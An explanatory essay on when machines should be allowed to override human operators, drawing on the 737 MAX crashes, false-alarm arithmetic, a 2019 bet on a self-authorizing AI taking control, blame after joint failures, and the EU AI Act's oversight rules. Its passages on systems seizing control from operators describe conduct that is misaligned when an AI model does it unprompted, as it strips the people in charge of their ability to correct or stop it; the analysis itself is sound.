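Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how dangerous a mistaken intervention can be. Boeing had added MCAS, a conventional software system that did not use AI, to make the aircraft handle like older 737s. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS adjusted the tail to push it down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain brought it back up, more than 20 times, before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea and killed 189 people. A similar false reading on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 led to a crash that killed another 157.

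Crews could stop MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor in the tail, but they first had to realise what was moving it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and Indonesian investigators concluded that this made it harder for the Lion Air crew to respond. MITRE, a US research organisation, cites a Washington Post report on pilots' anger at being "left in dark" about the software. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely.

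By the time of the Ethiopian flight, Boeing had told airlines how to respond. That crew used the switches but could not move the tail by hand at high speed. They apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. An override therefore protects people only if they understand what they are overriding and can control the system afterwards. Auto GCAS makes a brief manoeuvre that pilots already know from training, whereas MCAS kept repeating an action the crew had just reversed. Boeing's revised version compares the readings from both sensors and acts only once each time they indicate that the nose is too high.

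### How often would a takeover be justified?

Even an accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if the problem it looks for is rare. Suppose that pilots become incapacitated on one flight in 100,000, and that a detector finds 99% of these cases but also takes over by mistake on one normal flight in 10,000. These figures are invented. In 10 million flights, the results would be:

| | Machine takes over | Machine does nothing | Total |
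|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot incapacitated | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Pilot fit to fly | 1,000 | 9,998,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only 99 of the 1,099 takeovers (9%) are justified. For half to be justified, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one flight in 100,000.

Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what happens after a false takeover. Suppose only one incapacity in ten would otherwise end in a crash, because the other pilot usually lands safely. The detector then prevents about ten crashes. If the crew can't cancel a takeover, and one false takeover in 50 causes a crash, the system causes 20 crashes. If the crew can cancel, and this prevents 95% of those crashes, the system causes one.

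| | Crashes prevented | Crashes caused |
|---|---|---|
| Crew cannot cancel | 10 | 20 |
| Crew can cancel | 10 | 1 |

The second row assumes that incapacitated pilots don't cancel justified takeovers, but a pilot who wanted to crash would cancel them. Even if half of the ten crashes were deliberate and the pilot cancelled the takeover every time, the system would still prevent five crashes and cause one. Under these assumptions, a takeover system that pilots can cancel makes flying safer overall, even though it would not have prevented the Germanwings crash.

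Medical screening faces a similar problem. Most of the specialists the BEA consulted opposed extensive psychiatric evaluation of all pilots. Serious illness with sudden psychosis is rare and impossible to predict, and such checks could ground healthy pilots for long periods.

A coding agent can intervene on much weaker evidence, because its false alarms can take little time to dismiss. Suppose it asks a developer to confirm any command that seems likely to delete customer records. At a minute each, 1,000 needless questions would take about 17 hours, while 99 justified ones that each saved an eight-hour day would save 792 hours. The benefit would shrink if she got used to confirming commands without reading them, as people who supervise agents often do.

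The right to overrule should also depend on how much harm doing nothing could cause. The Modern War Institute proposes that a military agent could collect sensor data without approval, but would need a person's authorisation for a strike that might do irreversible harm, and would stop if none came. That rule suits a weapon because holding fire is usually the safer error, but it would not suit an aircraft four seconds from the ground with an unconscious pilot, which could crash while waiting for authorisation.

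### The 2019 wager

In 2019, in *Will a Self-Authorizing AI-Based System Take Control from a Human Operator?*, Lawless bet that this would happen. His colleague Ranjeev Mittu bet against it, and Donald Sofge acted as referee. Lawless later described the bet as a hunch that human-machine teams might operate autonomously within about five years, or by about 2024. He mentioned the bet again in 2024 without giving a result, and none seems to have been published since.

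The column that published the bet asked for predictions that a referee could judge "clearly and unambiguously", but the outcome of this bet depends on what "self-authorizing" means. Auto GCAS was taking control from pilots in 2014, but it follows fixed rules, and the Air Force authorised it in advance. In 2020 US regulators certified Garmin's Autoland, which can take over and land a small aircraft if the pilot stops responding. Lawless could reasonably claim that Autoland wins him the bet. Mittu could reply that people had decided beforehand exactly when the system could act, so it did not authorise itself.

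The *AI Bookie* column struggled to find participants. Bollacker and Paritosh (2021) report that researchers all approved of scientific betting but almost never offered a bet.

### Who is responsible when both fail?

A machine cannot be punished or pay compensation, so people and companies have to answer for a joint failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* cites her work and warns that people bear most of the blame for poorly designed systems.

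The Uber case partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its failure to guard against complacent drivers. Vasquez was partly to blame, because watching the road was her job. But Uber had given her a monotonous task that people are known to do badly, and had disabled the emergency braking that could have made up for her lapse.

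The F-35 pilot lost his command after the investigation, although the aircraft's equipment had failed first. But companies sometimes face consequences too. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a US criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive the regulator about MCAS.

Responsibility for harm should depend on whether each party had the information, time and authority to prevent it. The Lion Air crew had the authority to switch off the motor but had never been told about MCAS. Uber's engineers had all three when they disabled the brakes. The experiment in which testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands suggests that a supervisor who formally approves every action may have very little real control. Her employer should not be able to use her approval as proof that someone was in charge.

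Design decisions are an important part of responsibility for what an AI system does. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that once the military has put an AI system into service, the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed". The group wants the US Congress to require evidence about oversight and known failures before the military signs a contract. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* warns that as weapons become more autonomous, responsibility spreads across everyone who designed, authorised and used them.

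The facts on which such judgements depend can be hard to establish. In 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes the role of Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, June 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the cause remains disputed.

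### What does European law require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
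- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 adds that organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This partly addresses the problem of the nominal supervisor. But knowing about a bias does not remove it, just as warning people about a flattering chatbot did little to reduce its influence. A company could also train its staff about automation bias and still give them more decisions than they could properly check.

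These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 gives people power over machines but does not cover when a machine may overrule a person. A high-risk system that took control and could not be stopped would be hard to reconcile with Article 14. But the Act excludes military systems and leaves aircraft and cars largely to their own safety rules, so Article 14 would not apply directly to any of the aircraft or cars discussed here.
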